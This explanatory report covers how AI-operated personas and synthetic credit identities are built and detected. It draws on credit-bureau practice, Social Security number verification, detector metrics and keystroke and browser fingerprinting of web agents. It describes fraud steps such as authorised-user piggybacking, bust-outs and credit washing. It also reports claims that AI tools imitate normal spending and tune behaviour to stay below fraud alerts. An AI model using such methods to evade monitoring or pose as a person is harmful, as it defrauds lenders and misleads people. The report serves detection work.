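# Detecting AI-operated personas that mimic real people in identity and reputation systems

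## What an AI-operated persona is and what detection has to decide

An AI-operated persona is an account or identity run mainly by an AI agent but presented as a human, sometimes as a particular person. It might be a borrower with a credit file, a freelancer with good reviews, or a journalist with a list of published articles. Detecting one means working out, from the account's activity over weeks, months or years, that the person it presents is not the one running it.

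Identity systems and reputation systems are most at risk from AI-operated personas. Identity systems determine whether a person exists and is who they claim to be. They include credit bureaus, which keep files on how people borrow and repay, and the checks that banks run before opening an account or employers run before hiring. Reputation systems determine how far to trust someone who has already been admitted, using seller ratings, follower histories and the trust scores that marketplaces compute.

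Identity and reputation systems both reward a long, clean record because past conduct is an easy guide to future conduct and most cheats do not want to wait. In American credit, the record also counts as evidence that its owner exists. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes how a credit bureau opens a file on any new applicant, including one the lender turns down. That file then serves as "proof" of a person, and on-time repayments raise the credit limit. In reputation systems, participants with good standing attract more dealings, which bring more good ratings, whatever their underlying quality, as *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, points out. Waiting is a weaker safeguard once software can do it, because an agent can keep an account plausibly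 busy for a year at little cost to its operator and without the tedium that used to put people off.

### Four kinds of false identity

A false identity can draw heavily on real people or not at all, and how much it draws on them largely determines who could notice that it is false.

Someone who steals a real identity takes nearly every detail from the victim. For example, a thief opens a credit card with another person's name and number, and the victim finds a debt they never ran up. The victim is losing money and has reason to complain, so this fraud usually comes to light fairly quickly, according to the Federal Reserve.

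A synthetic identity combines real and invented details to describe a person who does not exist. The same paper gives the example of "Sam", a married copywriter of 30 with two children. Sam's Social Security number, the identifier that ties an American to a credit file, belongs to a five-year-old. His name, date of birth and documents are invented, his address is a post office box, and his social media photographs show other people. The child might not notice until applying for a first car loan or student loan at 18. By then the child would have to prove the number is theirs, because credit bureaus generally presume that whoever first used a number is its owner. A lender might notice sooner if Sam stops paying, but lenders often write off such a loss as ordinary bad debt without investigating.

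Definitions of synthetic identity vary. The 2019 paper also includes wholly fictitious identities, and a later definition by 12 fraud experts, published in the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined*, refers to combining personal information "to fabricate a person or entity". For detection, it helps to reserve the term for identities that mix real and invented information, because the real information belongs to someone who may eventually object. The experts also list a use they call "fraud for living", which means taking a job or renting a home under a synthetic identity with no plan to default on anything. Such an identity may never cause a loss that would prompt an investigation.

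Imitating a known individual means copying a face, a voice or a manner that other people recognise. On June 17, 2026, the American content creator Ashley Hetherington posted a TikTok video about dating as a Christian woman. In October, an Instagram account with the name Raven posted what looked like the same video, except that Hetherington now talked about Canadian job losses and US tariffs. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) compared the two. The hair and eyes matched closely (median pixel correlations of 0.90 and 0.84, where 1 is identical), but the mouth did not (0.61), because AI tools had redrawn it to fit a new voice. The reel looped 21 seconds of the original, forward and backward, for 200 seconds. Hetherington, or any follower who remembered the first video, could notice the copying. Across the network behind such videos, TikTok labelled only 4% of those built on real creators' footage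 as AI-generated.

An invented persona doesn't copy a real person, so no impersonated person can complain. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on seven fake journalists whose operators, apparently in Iran, had placed nearly 100 articles with roughly a dozen publications since July 2025. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors. An editor might have caught them by asking for a video call or the name of a former employer. OpenAI could see activity that editors could not, because the operators did part of the work on its service.

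People ran those seven journalist personas with AI as an assistant, and OpenAI said the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". In the Hetherington case, AI use is proven only for the faces, voices and scripts, and it is unclear who or what managed the accounts. Neither case is a clear example of an AI-operated persona, but both are good guides to what a detector would face, because an editor's inbox or a follower's feed would look much the same if an AI agent had done the rest of the work.

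### Three questions that need separate answers

Discussions of "fake accounts" often fail to separate three questions: whether an account is automated, whether it belongs to the person it claims to, and whether one party controls many such accounts. Accounts that appear to belong to different people but are controlled by one party are called Sybil accounts, and that party can use them to outvote or out-review everyone else.

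Specialists also group these questions together. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, uses one heading, "spoofing", for both an adversary who runs a swarm of individually valid identities and one who impersonates a single registered agent. Detecting the two attacks takes different evidence. Matching Raven's reel to Hetherington's original video shows that the woman in the reel never said those words, but not how many other accounts Raven's operator has. Steel answered that question by comparing accounts, and found at least 293 that shared a format, titles, captions and even typing errors. The comparison would have worked just as well if every video had been genuine.

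Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows the opposite combination. Everyone there expects automation, so the first question has an obvious answer. Yet Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals, an average of about 88 agents each. They take this as some evidence of fabricated identities. I think it is fairly weak evidence of deception, since a person may openly run dozens of agents, and the harm begins when somebody counts those agents as independent voices.

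Asking whether an account is automated causes the most trouble, because honest people increasingly use automation. A delegated agent is an AI agent that acts for a real person with that person's permission. For example, Perplexity's Comet can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against it, which a US appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, vacated in August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed with its claim under computer hacking laws. *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in the court's view, the user is the one accessing the site. The ruling is preliminary, covers one area of law, and leaves open many questions about agents' obligations to the sites they visit. But it fits the ordinary sense of the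 situation, in which a real customer with a real account wants the goods and pays for them, and software does the clicking.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a website should be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that this human has permitted the action. Many agents don't let a site verify any of this. They work through the user's own login, so they appear to the site as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this practice impersonation, a technical term that does not imply fraud, and recommends access tokens that name both the user and the agent. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, expects that some agents will sign their traffic, while others will use the customer's ordinary browser and may be indistinguishable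 from the customer. If he is right, undeclared automation is poor evidence of bad intent.

Conversely, a human impostor will pass any test of being human but is still committing fraud. The Federal Reserve notes that some people who use synthetic identities go to the bank in person with false papers, as someone posing as Sam could.

Honest and dishonest cases can overlap. Suppose a woman lets an agent run her account for months and answer her friends as though she were typing. She owns the account and gave permission, so the software is a delegated agent. But her friends are mistaken about whom they are talking to, so the account is also an AI-operated persona. A bank might not mind, as long as she remains liable for what the agent does, but the members of a dating site probably would. After IETF 127, a meeting of engineers who write the internet's technical standards, Flanagan (2026), in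 *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked why anyone wants to identify agents. A detector's operator has to answer that question before deciding what the detector should flag.

### What agents can do that earlier bots could not

Earlier social bots mostly followed prewritten rules, so an unexpected question could expose them. A current agent is a large language model inside software that runs in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. Reid and colleagues describe the additions that matter for a persona. A memory module lets an agent keep track of what it did earlier. Access to graphical interfaces lets it use the same web pages and buttons as a person, so a site has no special connection to spot. The language model writes the agent's side of the conversation and can adjust its tone and arguments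 to the people it is talking to.

The length of task that agents can complete without help has also grown rapidly since late 2024, though the measurements come mainly from software engineering, where an agent can check its work as it goes. An agent keeping up a consistent human life for a year has no comparable way to check its work, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents can lose track over long contexts and that early errors compound. It is unclear how long this weakness will last. Consumer agents such as OpenClaw already take on open-ended requests, and some now appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

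The change is easiest to measure in conversation. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into three-member teams for live text chats. The teams ranked survival items, wrote creatively or discussed ethical dilemmas. Many teams included one or two undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, each participant judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or answered "not sure".

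### How to read a detector's results

The experiment's counts can be used to explain the measures in detection research. In the table, "AI" counts as a flag, and "human" and "not sure" count as no flag.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammate | 217 | 468 | 685 |
| Human teammate | 245 | 642 | 887 |
| Total | 462 | 1,110 | 1,572 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 217 of 462, or 47%. *Recall* is the share of AI teammates that the participants caught, here 217 of 685, or 32%. A detector can raise one at the expense of the other by flagging nearly everyone or hardly anyone, so researchers often report *F1*, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 is high only when both are high, and here it is 0.38.

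The *false positive rate* is the share of real people whom a detector wrongly flags, which in this table is 245 of 887, or 28%. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 53% here. An innocent user would care about the false positive rate because it is their chance of being flagged, while a moderator reviewing a flagged account needs to know how often flags are wrong.

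The *base rate* is the share of all accounts that are AI-operated. The researchers set it at 44% here (685 of 1,572). Random flagging would also have given a precision of 44%, so the participants' 47% is only slightly better than chance. On a real platform the base rate is usually unknown and may be far lower, which would reduce precision even if the detector stayed the same. Accuracy obscures this because it also counts every unflagged human as a correct answer. By that measure the participants were right 55% of the time, while someone who never flagged anyone would have scored 56%.

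These figures describe a single cut-off between suspicious accounts and the rest. Software detectors usually give each account a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off above which to act. *AUC* ("area under the curve") summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI account scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that every AI account scores higher than every human one.

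Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on the wording and timing of the same chats. In teams of two humans and one AI, it reached an AUC of 0.983 and identified the AI teammate 95% of the time. Timing contributed almost nothing. The AI agents used fewer function words (small words such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone, but participants often attributed their suspicions to fast replies or a scripted feel. The cues in the chats predicted participants' verdicts with an AUC of only 0.527, so people were hardly using them.

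That result is somewhat encouraging for software detectors. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples of the same agents it was tested on, all in one chat environment, and Yan and colleagues caution that agents of another design may leave different traces. Its score also reflects only how well it detects automation. It would have been just as likely to flag an agent acting with its owner's full permission as a fraudulent one that chatted in the same style.

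## How false credit identities are built and found

People maintained false borrower identities for years before software could, so consumer credit is a useful example of how a patient impostor operates. Most of the evidence is American and mainly concerns whether the person named on an account exists. A credit file lists debts and payments but not who or what made them, and many honest customers already pay their bills automatically. A lender may therefore discover that Sam, the copywriter with a five-year-old's Social Security number, is fictitious, but not whether a human or an AI agent ran his accounts.

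### From the first application to the bust-out

The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes the usual sequence. A fraudster assembles an identity, applies for credit until a lender approves, builds a good credit record, then uses all the available credit and disappears.

Sam's first application will probably fail because he has no credit history, but it still creates a credit file for him. The Federal Reserve's *Allure of a Synthetic to a Fraudster*, a guide for financial institutions, explains that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main US law on credit files, requires a bureau to open a file when an applicant has none. The new file contains little more than Sam's details and a dated enquiry. A lender that checks the date can see that a 30-year-old man had no credit record until last month.

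Repeated applications add more enquiries to the file. They also leave Sam's phone number and address with every lender he tries, and the device and network address if he applies online. A company that screens applicants for many lenders can compare these details across applications, while a single lender sees only the applications it receives. The Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) calls the application the most likely point of detection. Device checks cover only part of the problem. A study by the fraud-detection company ID Analytics found that only half of synthetic identities applied through digital channels.

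Once a lender accepts Sam, his operator can build credit slowly or borrow someone else's history. The slow way is often a secured card, which is backed by the customer's deposit. The faster way is to become an authorised user, someone allowed to spend on another person's card. The authorised user's file often takes on the main cardholder's payment history, so Sam could acquire years of good history almost at once. His file would then include a card older than any other trace of him. The same thing can happen when parents add a teenager to their card, so a lender has to look at who else is on the account. Family members usually share a surname or a city, so dozens of authorised users with neither in common suggest that someone is using the card to give several false identities a history.

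The false account then becomes a sleeper account, which behaves like a normal customer's while it builds a good record. The operator makes small purchases and pays them off for months or sometimes years, and the lender raises the credit limit. Checks on payment behaviour don't catch the account because its payments are normal. According to the Federal Reserve's guide, detection has to examine the identity itself, but institutions tend not to verify a customer's identity again once the account is open.

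Another year of on-time payments does little to show whether a customer is honest or a sleeper, because a lender would expect them from both. The payments may still lead the lender to raise the credit limit, which would increase the eventual loss if the customer is a sleeper. Waiting helps mainly when new information arrives from outside the account. For example, the child who owns Sam's number might apply for a student loan, or another account at Sam's address might default and lead an investigator to his.

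The sequence ends in a bust-out, in which the fraudster uses all the credit the false identity has gained, with no intention of repaying it. The lender sees heavy spending and missed payments, and then its collections team can't find anyone to collect from. Some fraudsters use up the credit, send a payment that will later bounce, and spend again before it does. In the Federal Reserve's example, this turns a $20,000 credit line into a $40,000 loss. A lender could avoid the second half of that loss by waiting for unusually large payments to clear before restoring the credit, though this would annoy honest customers who had just paid off a large balance.

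Fraudsters often open several accounts at one institution, and a bust-out on one probably means bust-outs on the others at around the same time. A bank that can quickly connect Sam's credit card to his car loan might still save some of the money.

Fraudsters can sometimes keep using an identity after a bust-out. In "credit washing", the fraudster tells a credit bureau that an identity thief ran up the unpaid debts. According to the 2020 paper, the lender then has four days to respond, and the bureau must delete the entry if the lender misses the deadline. Genuine victims need that protection, but a 2017 rule change that removed the need for a police report made both genuine and false claims easier. Deletion removes the entry from the bureau's file, but the lender can keep its own record of the account and the dispute.

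TransUnion, one of the three large US credit bureaus, launched separate risk scores for synthetic identities and credit washing in October 2026. McConvey (2026), in *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores*, reports that lenders can use them both to detect fraud and to explain a refusal of credit. The explanation gives a real person with a bad score a reason they can dispute.

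### Why a short credit file is ambiguous

The 2019 paper gives the example of a 40-year-old applicant with a six-month credit file. Most people who have spent their adult lives in the United States have borrowed something by 40, so a lender would expect many years of entries. A synthetic identity's file starts with its first application, so it would look like this one six months later.

Suppose a real engineer moved from Lagos to Chicago last year, aged 39. She received a Social Security number and applied for a card, and a bureau opened a file on her. Six months later, her file is as thin as the false one. She may also have a secured card, a common way for newcomers to start borrowing. The Federal Reserve lists thin files, secured credit and recently issued numbers as characteristics of synthetic identities, so she could match all three without having done anything wrong. It warns that judging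 by file length alone could shut out immigrants like her, as well as people who have recently gained access to credit after poverty or prison.

A rule that flags applicants whose credit files are far too short for their stated age could flag mostly real people, because synthetic identities are rare. SentiLink, a company that sells fraud-detection software, reported finding them in 0.3% to 0.6% of new accounts. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications, 500 of them synthetic, and that the rule flags 60% of the synthetic applicants and 2% of the real ones (both percentages are invented for illustration). It would flag 300 synthetic applicants and 1,990 real people, so 87% of its flags would be wrong even though its false positive rate is only 2%.

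A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose the lender also looks for a phone number or address that other applicants have used, and finds one for half of the 300 synthetic applicants but only 1% of the 1,990 real people. That leaves 150 synthetic applicants and about 20 real ones flagged, so 88% of the flags are correct. But newcomers often live with relatives or other newcomers. If 10% of the real people share a phone number or address, the lender flags about 199 of them, and only 43% of the flags are correct. The Federal Reserve recommends combining several characteristics, which is good advice as long as the same innocent circumstance doesn't explain all of them.

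Another signal is where an identity first appears. Real Americans tend to enter official records through a birth or a driver's licence, while synthetic identities are reportedly more likely to appear first at a credit bureau. LexisNexis, a data company, found that the number of identities first reported by a bureau grew sharply after 2011 and rose by 800% in 2015, while the total number of new US identities stayed roughly constant. This suggests that synthetic identities increased, but LexisNexis counted how identities entered the records, not how many were confirmed frauds.

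The Social Security Administration began assigning numbers at random in 2011. Until then, the first three digits were tied to a place and the rest followed a predictable order, so a lender could compare a number with the applicant's background. Numbers issued since 2011 belong mostly to children and recent arrivals. A 40-year-old who has one is therefore quite likely to be either an immigrant or someone using a child's number, and a lender can't tell which from the number alone.

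Lenders can avoid some of this ambiguity by comparing accounts with each other, which the industry calls link analysis. Two adults who claim the same Social Security number can't both be right, although one of them may have made a typing error. A shared street address or network address is weaker evidence, because it might belong to a student residence or a whole office. The 2020 paper mentions a company that looks for links to known synthetic identities across hundreds of financial institutions. Methods for finding Sybil accounts apply similar reasoning to whole networks of trust. Link analysis should also remain fairly effective against AI agents. An agent can make ten identities spend money in ten different ways, but each identity still needs a Social Security number, an address and a phone, and reusing any of them creates a link.

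Lenders can also look for signs of a life outside the credit system. The 2020 paper describes it as a red flag when a 50-year-old's email address has been active for only six months and no account is more than five years old. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) describes synthetic identities as shallow compared with real people, who accumulate utility bills, fishing licences and fantasy football championships. It also warns that generative AI can invent supporting records, including records of synthetic parents.

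A long history is hardest to fake when a third party records the dates, as an email provider does when an address is created. An agent that runs an identity for three years will have a three-year-old email address, but it can't have used that address in 2005. A 50-year-old man whose records all begin in 2023 still looks strange in 2026. This check is much less useful for young adults, whose records are short anyway.

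### Checking a number against Social Security records

The most direct way to tell Sam from the engineer is to ask the Social Security Administration (SSA), which issues the numbers. Since June 2020, lenders have been able to do this through the electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification service (eCBSV). The applicant first consents in writing, on paper or electronically. The lender, or a company acting for it, then sends the applicant's name, date of birth and Social Security number, and SSA replies at once with a "yes" if all three match its records or a "no" if they don't. SSA also indicates whether its records show that the number's owner has died.

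The service should return "no" for Sam, because his number belongs to a child with another name and date of birth, and "yes" for the engineer, however short her credit file is. Congress had people like her in mind when it ordered the service. The CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association, quotes the 2018 law as naming "minors and recent immigrants" among the groups that synthetic identity fraud hurts most.

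SSA's 2026 *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)* cautions that a match, returned as a "yes", doesn't prove applicants are who they claim to be. A thief who has stolen someone's full details would also get a "yes". Experts who spoke to the Federal Reserve for its 2020 paper expected some fraudsters to move to ordinary identity theft for that reason. An AI-operated persona built on a complete stolen identity would pass too, unless the lender also checked the applicant's face or documents against that identity, which deepfakes make harder.

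A "no" can also be wrong. For *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, interviewed 16 companies that used the service or might have used it. Ten complained that a bare "no" could mean fraud, a typing error or another version of a name. SSA officials resisted giving more detail, partly because it might help a fraudster adjust false information until it matched. SSA has since changed its position, and its web page, *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*, now describes a response that names the mismatched item. The lender is not allowed to pass this on to the applicant. That makes sense as a protection against fraudsters, but an honest applicant whose birth date is wrong in SSA's records won't learn of the error from the lender.

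It is unclear how often SSA gives a false "no". *Numident Verification Systems* (2026), an audit by SSA's inspector general, examined five systems that match outside reports to Social Security records, but not eCBSV. The auditors chose 30 failed matches by judgement and found that better criteria would have matched all of them, but a sample chosen this way doesn't give an error rate. The reports typically failed because they gave "Gene" for "Eugene", or only one half of a double surname. SSA had also known since at least 2015 that one system could not match surnames of exactly seven letters, and had not fixed the problem by August 2025.

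SSA officials had told GAO that the agency used the same matching logic across more than 3,500 data exchanges, but the inspector general found that the criteria differed between systems. If eCBSV has similar weaknesses, its errors would disproportionately affect people with double or transliterated surnames. Many of them would be recent immigrants, the group that otherwise gains most from the check.

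Use of the service is well below what SSA planned for. In 2020 it projected that 123 direct users would make 1.1 billion checks a year. In the 2024 fiscal year, 21 direct users made 58 million checks, about 5% of that projection and down from 76.8 million the year before. SSA's *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025) projected 68 million a year from then on. Most direct users are credit bureaus or other companies that run checks for lenders, and GAO counted about 946 financial institutions that used the service through them in the 2023 fiscal year. But the United States has several thousand banks and credit unions, so many probably open accounts without it.

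Cost is one reason, and several companies told GAO that they responded to rising fees by checking only their riskier customers or products. SSA cut the fees in April 2025, and they now range from $5,100 a year for up to 10,000 checks to about $5.9 million for up to 200 million. A company that uses every check it is allowed pays 51 cents per check at the lowest tier and about 3 cents at the highest.

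The 2020 paper explains that lenders could use the service only for new accounts, because privacy law prevents SSA from disclosing information without the person's consent. A lender therefore can't check a sleeper that opened its account before the lender signed up, at least until the sleeper applies for something else. SSA's *eCBSV Archive*, a set of answers for applicants to the service, adds that users may not store SSA's response, only the fact that they made the check. The service is open only to financial institutions and companies acting for them, so a marketplace or dating site can't use it to screen its members.

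### How many synthetic identities lenders miss

The most quoted figure on detection comes from ID Analytics, which reported in 2019 that conventional fraud models failed to flag 85% to 95% of applicants it considered likely to be synthetic. Those models were built to catch identity thieves, who spend quickly before the victim notices, so it is unsurprising that they missed people who behave like patient customers. But ID Analytics measured the models against its own judgment of which applicants were likely synthetic. If some of those applicants were real people with short credit histories, not flagging them was correct. The figure is also seven years old, and lenders have since adopted models built for synthetic identities.

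One of these did much better, at least in beta tests. A credit union told the Federal Reserve that its machine-learning tool had flagged about 85% of applications from synthetic identities (the tool's recall). The paper doesn't give the false positive rate, and a tool that flagged every applicant with a short credit file might also have high recall while turning away most newcomers.

A lender "charges off" a debt when it gives up expecting payment and records a loss. TransUnion found that the average charge-off rate among likely synthetic identities in a loan portfolio was under 30%. In its 2019 paper, the Federal Reserve inferred that the other 70% were temporarily behaving like normal customers. Many probably were sleepers. But some may have been real people whom TransUnion wrongly suspected, and others may have been using a synthetic identity to rent a home or hold a job, with no plan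 to default. The charge-off rate can't distinguish these three groups because they all pay their bills.

Estimates from Coalesce, an AI company, support the same conclusion. Coalesce put synthetic identities at under 1% of loans but slightly more than 20% of losses, with the average loss on a synthetic identity 4.6 times a typical one. If synthetic identities made up exactly 1% of loans, they would default about 5.4 times as often as other borrowers. With a 4% default rate among ordinary borrowers, about 22% of synthetic ones would default, so a lender checking on any given day would find most of them up to date with their payments. Coalesce and SentiLink both used data from smaller institutions, so their estimates may not apply to large banks.

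### When lenders record fraud as bad debt

Lenders often write off a bust-out as an ordinary credit loss because it can look the same as a real person's default when payments stop, and an investigation to tell them apart may cost more than it recovers.

When a lender records a false identity's unpaid balance as bad debt instead of fraud, the investigation ends too soon, because that record gives the lender no reason to search for other accounts with the same Social Security number, name or address. The credit bureaus also remove the bad debt from the file after seven years. The Federal Reserve warns that fraudsters can then rebuild the same identity's credit and again borrow to the limit without repaying.

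The mistake also gets into the data that lenders use to build detectors. A typical detector learns from past accounts labelled "fraud" or "not fraud", and gives a high score to new accounts that resemble the fraudulent ones. Every bust-out that a lender books as bad debt is labelled "not fraud", and so are sleepers, because nobody has found them yet. As a result, the detector learns to treat some synthetic identities as honest customers.

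The same labels also make tests of detectors unreliable. Suppose a lender has 200,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are synthetic. Suppose also that 300 of the synthetic accounts have busted out, in line with TransUnion's figure, and that the lender recognised only 100 of those as fraud. A perfect detector would flag all 1,000, but 900 of the flags would count as false alarms under the lender's labels, giving a precision of 10%. A detector that flagged only the 100 known cases would appear flawless, so a lender comparing the two on its own data would buy the worse one.

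Mislabeling fraud as bad debt could also hurt honest borrowers. If synthetic identities cause a fifth of losses, as Coalesce estimated, and lenders book much of that as bad debt, then the models that set interest rates will overestimate the risk of short credit files. Newcomers with short files would then pay higher rates.

Lenders can partly repair the labels by reviewing old losses to check whether anyone ever found the borrower and whether other accounts used the same number or phone. The 2020 paper also recommends a shared definition of synthetic identity fraud, so that lenders can compare results. Sharing the data itself is harder. US law allows financial institutions to exchange some information about suspected crimes, but some are unsure what the law covers, and others worry about privacy or about helping their competitors.

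### What the loss estimates count

If lenders mislabel many of their losses, nobody can calculate the cost of synthetic identities just by adding up recorded losses. Published estimates differ enormously, partly for that reason and partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate by | Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auriemma Group | 2016 | $6 billion | Losses of US lenders |
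| Unnamed study | 2020 | $20 billion | Losses, scope unclear |
| Mitek and Datos Insights | 2020 | $1.8 billion | US losses on unsecured credit |
| US Treasury's financial crimes unit | 2021 | $182 million | Potential fraud in reports filed by financial institutions |
| FiVerity | 2023 | $35 billion | Losses, scope unclear |
| Mitek and Datos Insights | 2026 (projected) | Over $3.1 billion | US losses on unsecured credit |

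The Treasury's figure is the lowest because it includes only what institutions recognised and reported. They filed about 3,000 reports, averaging roughly $60,000 each. That is four times the $15,000 average loss per case that Auriemma estimated for 2016, so the reports may mostly cover large cases or groups of accounts. GAO says the total is probably an underestimate because institutions miss many cases or record them as credit losses.

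Mitek, which sells fraud prevention, and Datos Insights, a research firm, count only unsecured credit, which is lending without collateral, such as credit cards and personal loans. Their estimate leaves out car loans, mortgages and fraud against government programmes. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reports their projection for 2026 and an annual growth rate of about 16%. Growth from $1.8 billion to $3.1 billion over six years averages only about 9.5% a year, so the 16% must refer to a shorter period or to something other than these losses.

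FiVerity runs a platform where institutions share information about fraud. A Boston Fed column quotes FiVerity's $35 billion figure without explaining which losses or countries it covers. The column also discusses pandemic benefit fraud, illegal money transfers and scams that trick real people into handing over personal data, so the total may well extend beyond lending. It is about 11 times the Mitek and Datos projection for 2026. The two estimates for 2020 differ by the same factor. A gap that large is more likely to come from differences in scope and method than from counting errors.

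The Mitek and Datos figure is the most useful of these for a lender because its scope is clear. None of the estimates separates accounts run by AI agents from those run by people. A rising total could mean that AI is making fraud cheaper, but it could equally be due to more lending, more stolen data or better recognition of old losses.

### Whether AI can keep an account looking normal

The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?*, a 2026 article for financial institutions, claims that fraudsters program AI tools to imitate normal spending by choosing plausible shops, amounts and times. It also claims that AI systems continually analyse which behaviour sets off fraud alerts and adjust to stay below the thresholds, so that synthetic identities last longer. If both claims are right, watching an account's transactions for longer would help even less than it did with sleepers run by hand.

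The article gives no case, data or source for either claim, but it cites an industry report that synthetic identity fraud grew eightfold worldwide between 2024 and 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the much slower growth in US credit losses, unless the two measure different things, such as attempts and successful frauds. The survey by Mitek and Datos helps only a little more. Four in ten of the institutions surveyed said they were already seeing more attacks tied to AI. An institution can sometimes recognise an AI-generated document when someone opens an account, but it has no comparable way of knowing that an agent chose a routine purchase such as groceries.

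An AI agent could plausibly imitate normal spending because the task is simple. In 2019, fraudsters were already passing as normal customers by making small purchases and paying them off. An agent with access to a card and a bank account could follow the same routine. Automation would save labour, since software could maintain thousands of identities, while one person might manage a few dozen by hand. That would change the profit calculation for long-lived personas even if no single account became more convincing.

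Adjusting to fraud alerts is harder, because the agent has to find out that an alert has occurred. It can see a declined payment or a frozen card, but not a rising risk score inside the bank or an analyst marking the account for later review. An operator with many accounts could learn faster by pooling what happens to each. But if the accounts all changed their behaviour shortly after one was blocked, a lender could look for that pattern, which unrelated customers wouldn't share.

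Banks have the data to test whether agents are learning from alerts. If agents are learning, alerts on confirmed synthetic accounts should become rarer as the accounts age, and accounts that the same group opened later should set off fewer alerts from the start. A bank would need to compare these accounts with legitimate accounts of the same age, since alerts may also become rarer as it gets to know a customer. It would also need to include synthetic accounts found through links or Social Security checks, because studying only those caught by alerts would leave out accounts whose agents had learned to avoid alerts.

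## Typing, mouse movement and browser signals

A lender can see that a customer paid a card bill, but not whether a person or an AI agent clicked the button. The bank's website can record evidence of this, such as keystrokes, scrolling and mouse movements. In 2026, four research groups used this kind of data, or details of the visitor's browser and connection, to tell agents from people, and all four made almost no errors. But the visits they studied lasted minutes and most of the agents were not trying to hide, so it is less clear how well these methods would detect a persona that has been active for a year.

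### What a website can record

Some signals arrive before the page has loaded. Every connection comes from an IP address, and commercial databases list which addresses belong to data centres, where some agents run. To set up encryption through a protocol called TLS, the browser first sends the site a list of the encryption methods it supports, which differs between programs. A visitor that claims to be Chrome but sends a list typical of a simple download script probably isn't Chrome.

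A script on a web page can read the screen size, installed fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and many other details. Together they form a browser fingerprint, which is often distinctive enough to recognise a returning device.

The script can also record the time of every key press, click, scroll and pointer movement. A site can use these records to compute a behavioural fingerprint, which takes longer to collect and consists of measurable habits of typing, pointing, scrolling and timing that help to identify who or what is using a device. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested six agent frameworks alongside people and conventional web crawlers. After three requests to the site, the study's classifier could identify the visitor's type with an F1 above 0.6, relying mostly on network signals. With the full record of each visit, it made no errors. Some pages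 were designed to bring out differences between visitors, including one that hid a button until the pointer passed over a panel, because an agent that reads the page's code might find the button without moving the pointer there.

Software first reduces each visit to a list of numbers, such as the average time between keystrokes. A training algorithm then looks for rules that separate labelled examples of each type of visitor. A decision tree is a series of branching tests, such as whether the visitor pasted text or whether the pointer moved between clicks. XGBoost, which several of these studies used, builds many small trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs into a score for each type of visitor. The site can then admit, challenge or block a visitor that scores as an agent.

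Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, sells a system that works this way, which Elmore and Wolters describe in *Introducing Precursor*. Cloudflare inserts a script into a customer's pages that sends batches of pointer, keyboard and focus events to its servers. Separate checks there compare the events, and one tests whether keystrokes occur only while a text box is active. The results adjust a "bot score" for the whole session, which the site's security rules can act on. The script records typing rhythm but not which keys the visitor pressed. Elmore and Wolters argue that software can look human in short bursts but struggles to do so for an entire session. That is plausible, but they give no accuracy figures.

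### Seven agents and 56 students

The most informative test is *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), because people and agents did the same tasks on the same website. They booked a flight, put three cheap keyboards in a shopping cart, and read a forum thread and posted a summary of it. The seven agents were OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent completed 1,000 trials, while 56 undergraduates repeated the tasks on their own computers and produced 546 sessions.

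The researchers trained XGBoost to sort sessions into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. They used 80% of the sessions for training and the rest for testing. The average F1 was 0.82 with 418 browser features, 0.9994 with 50 behavioural features, and 1 with both sets.

The browser features did worse mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. A browser fingerprint mostly describes the machine, not its user, so the test may overstate how well browser features separate agents from people, because the students used their own computers while the agents ran on the researchers' computers or on servers run by the agents' makers. Wang and colleagues warn that the lack of overlap in their data doesn't mean people and agents never share a fingerprint. A customer's agent often runs in the customer's own browser, so much of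 its fingerprint would be the customer's.

Typing was much more revealing. The table gives average times in milliseconds for the students and for the agents that pressed individual keys.

| Visitor | Gap between keys | Time each key was held |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 120 | 97 |
| Skyvern | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | 1.4 | 52.9 |
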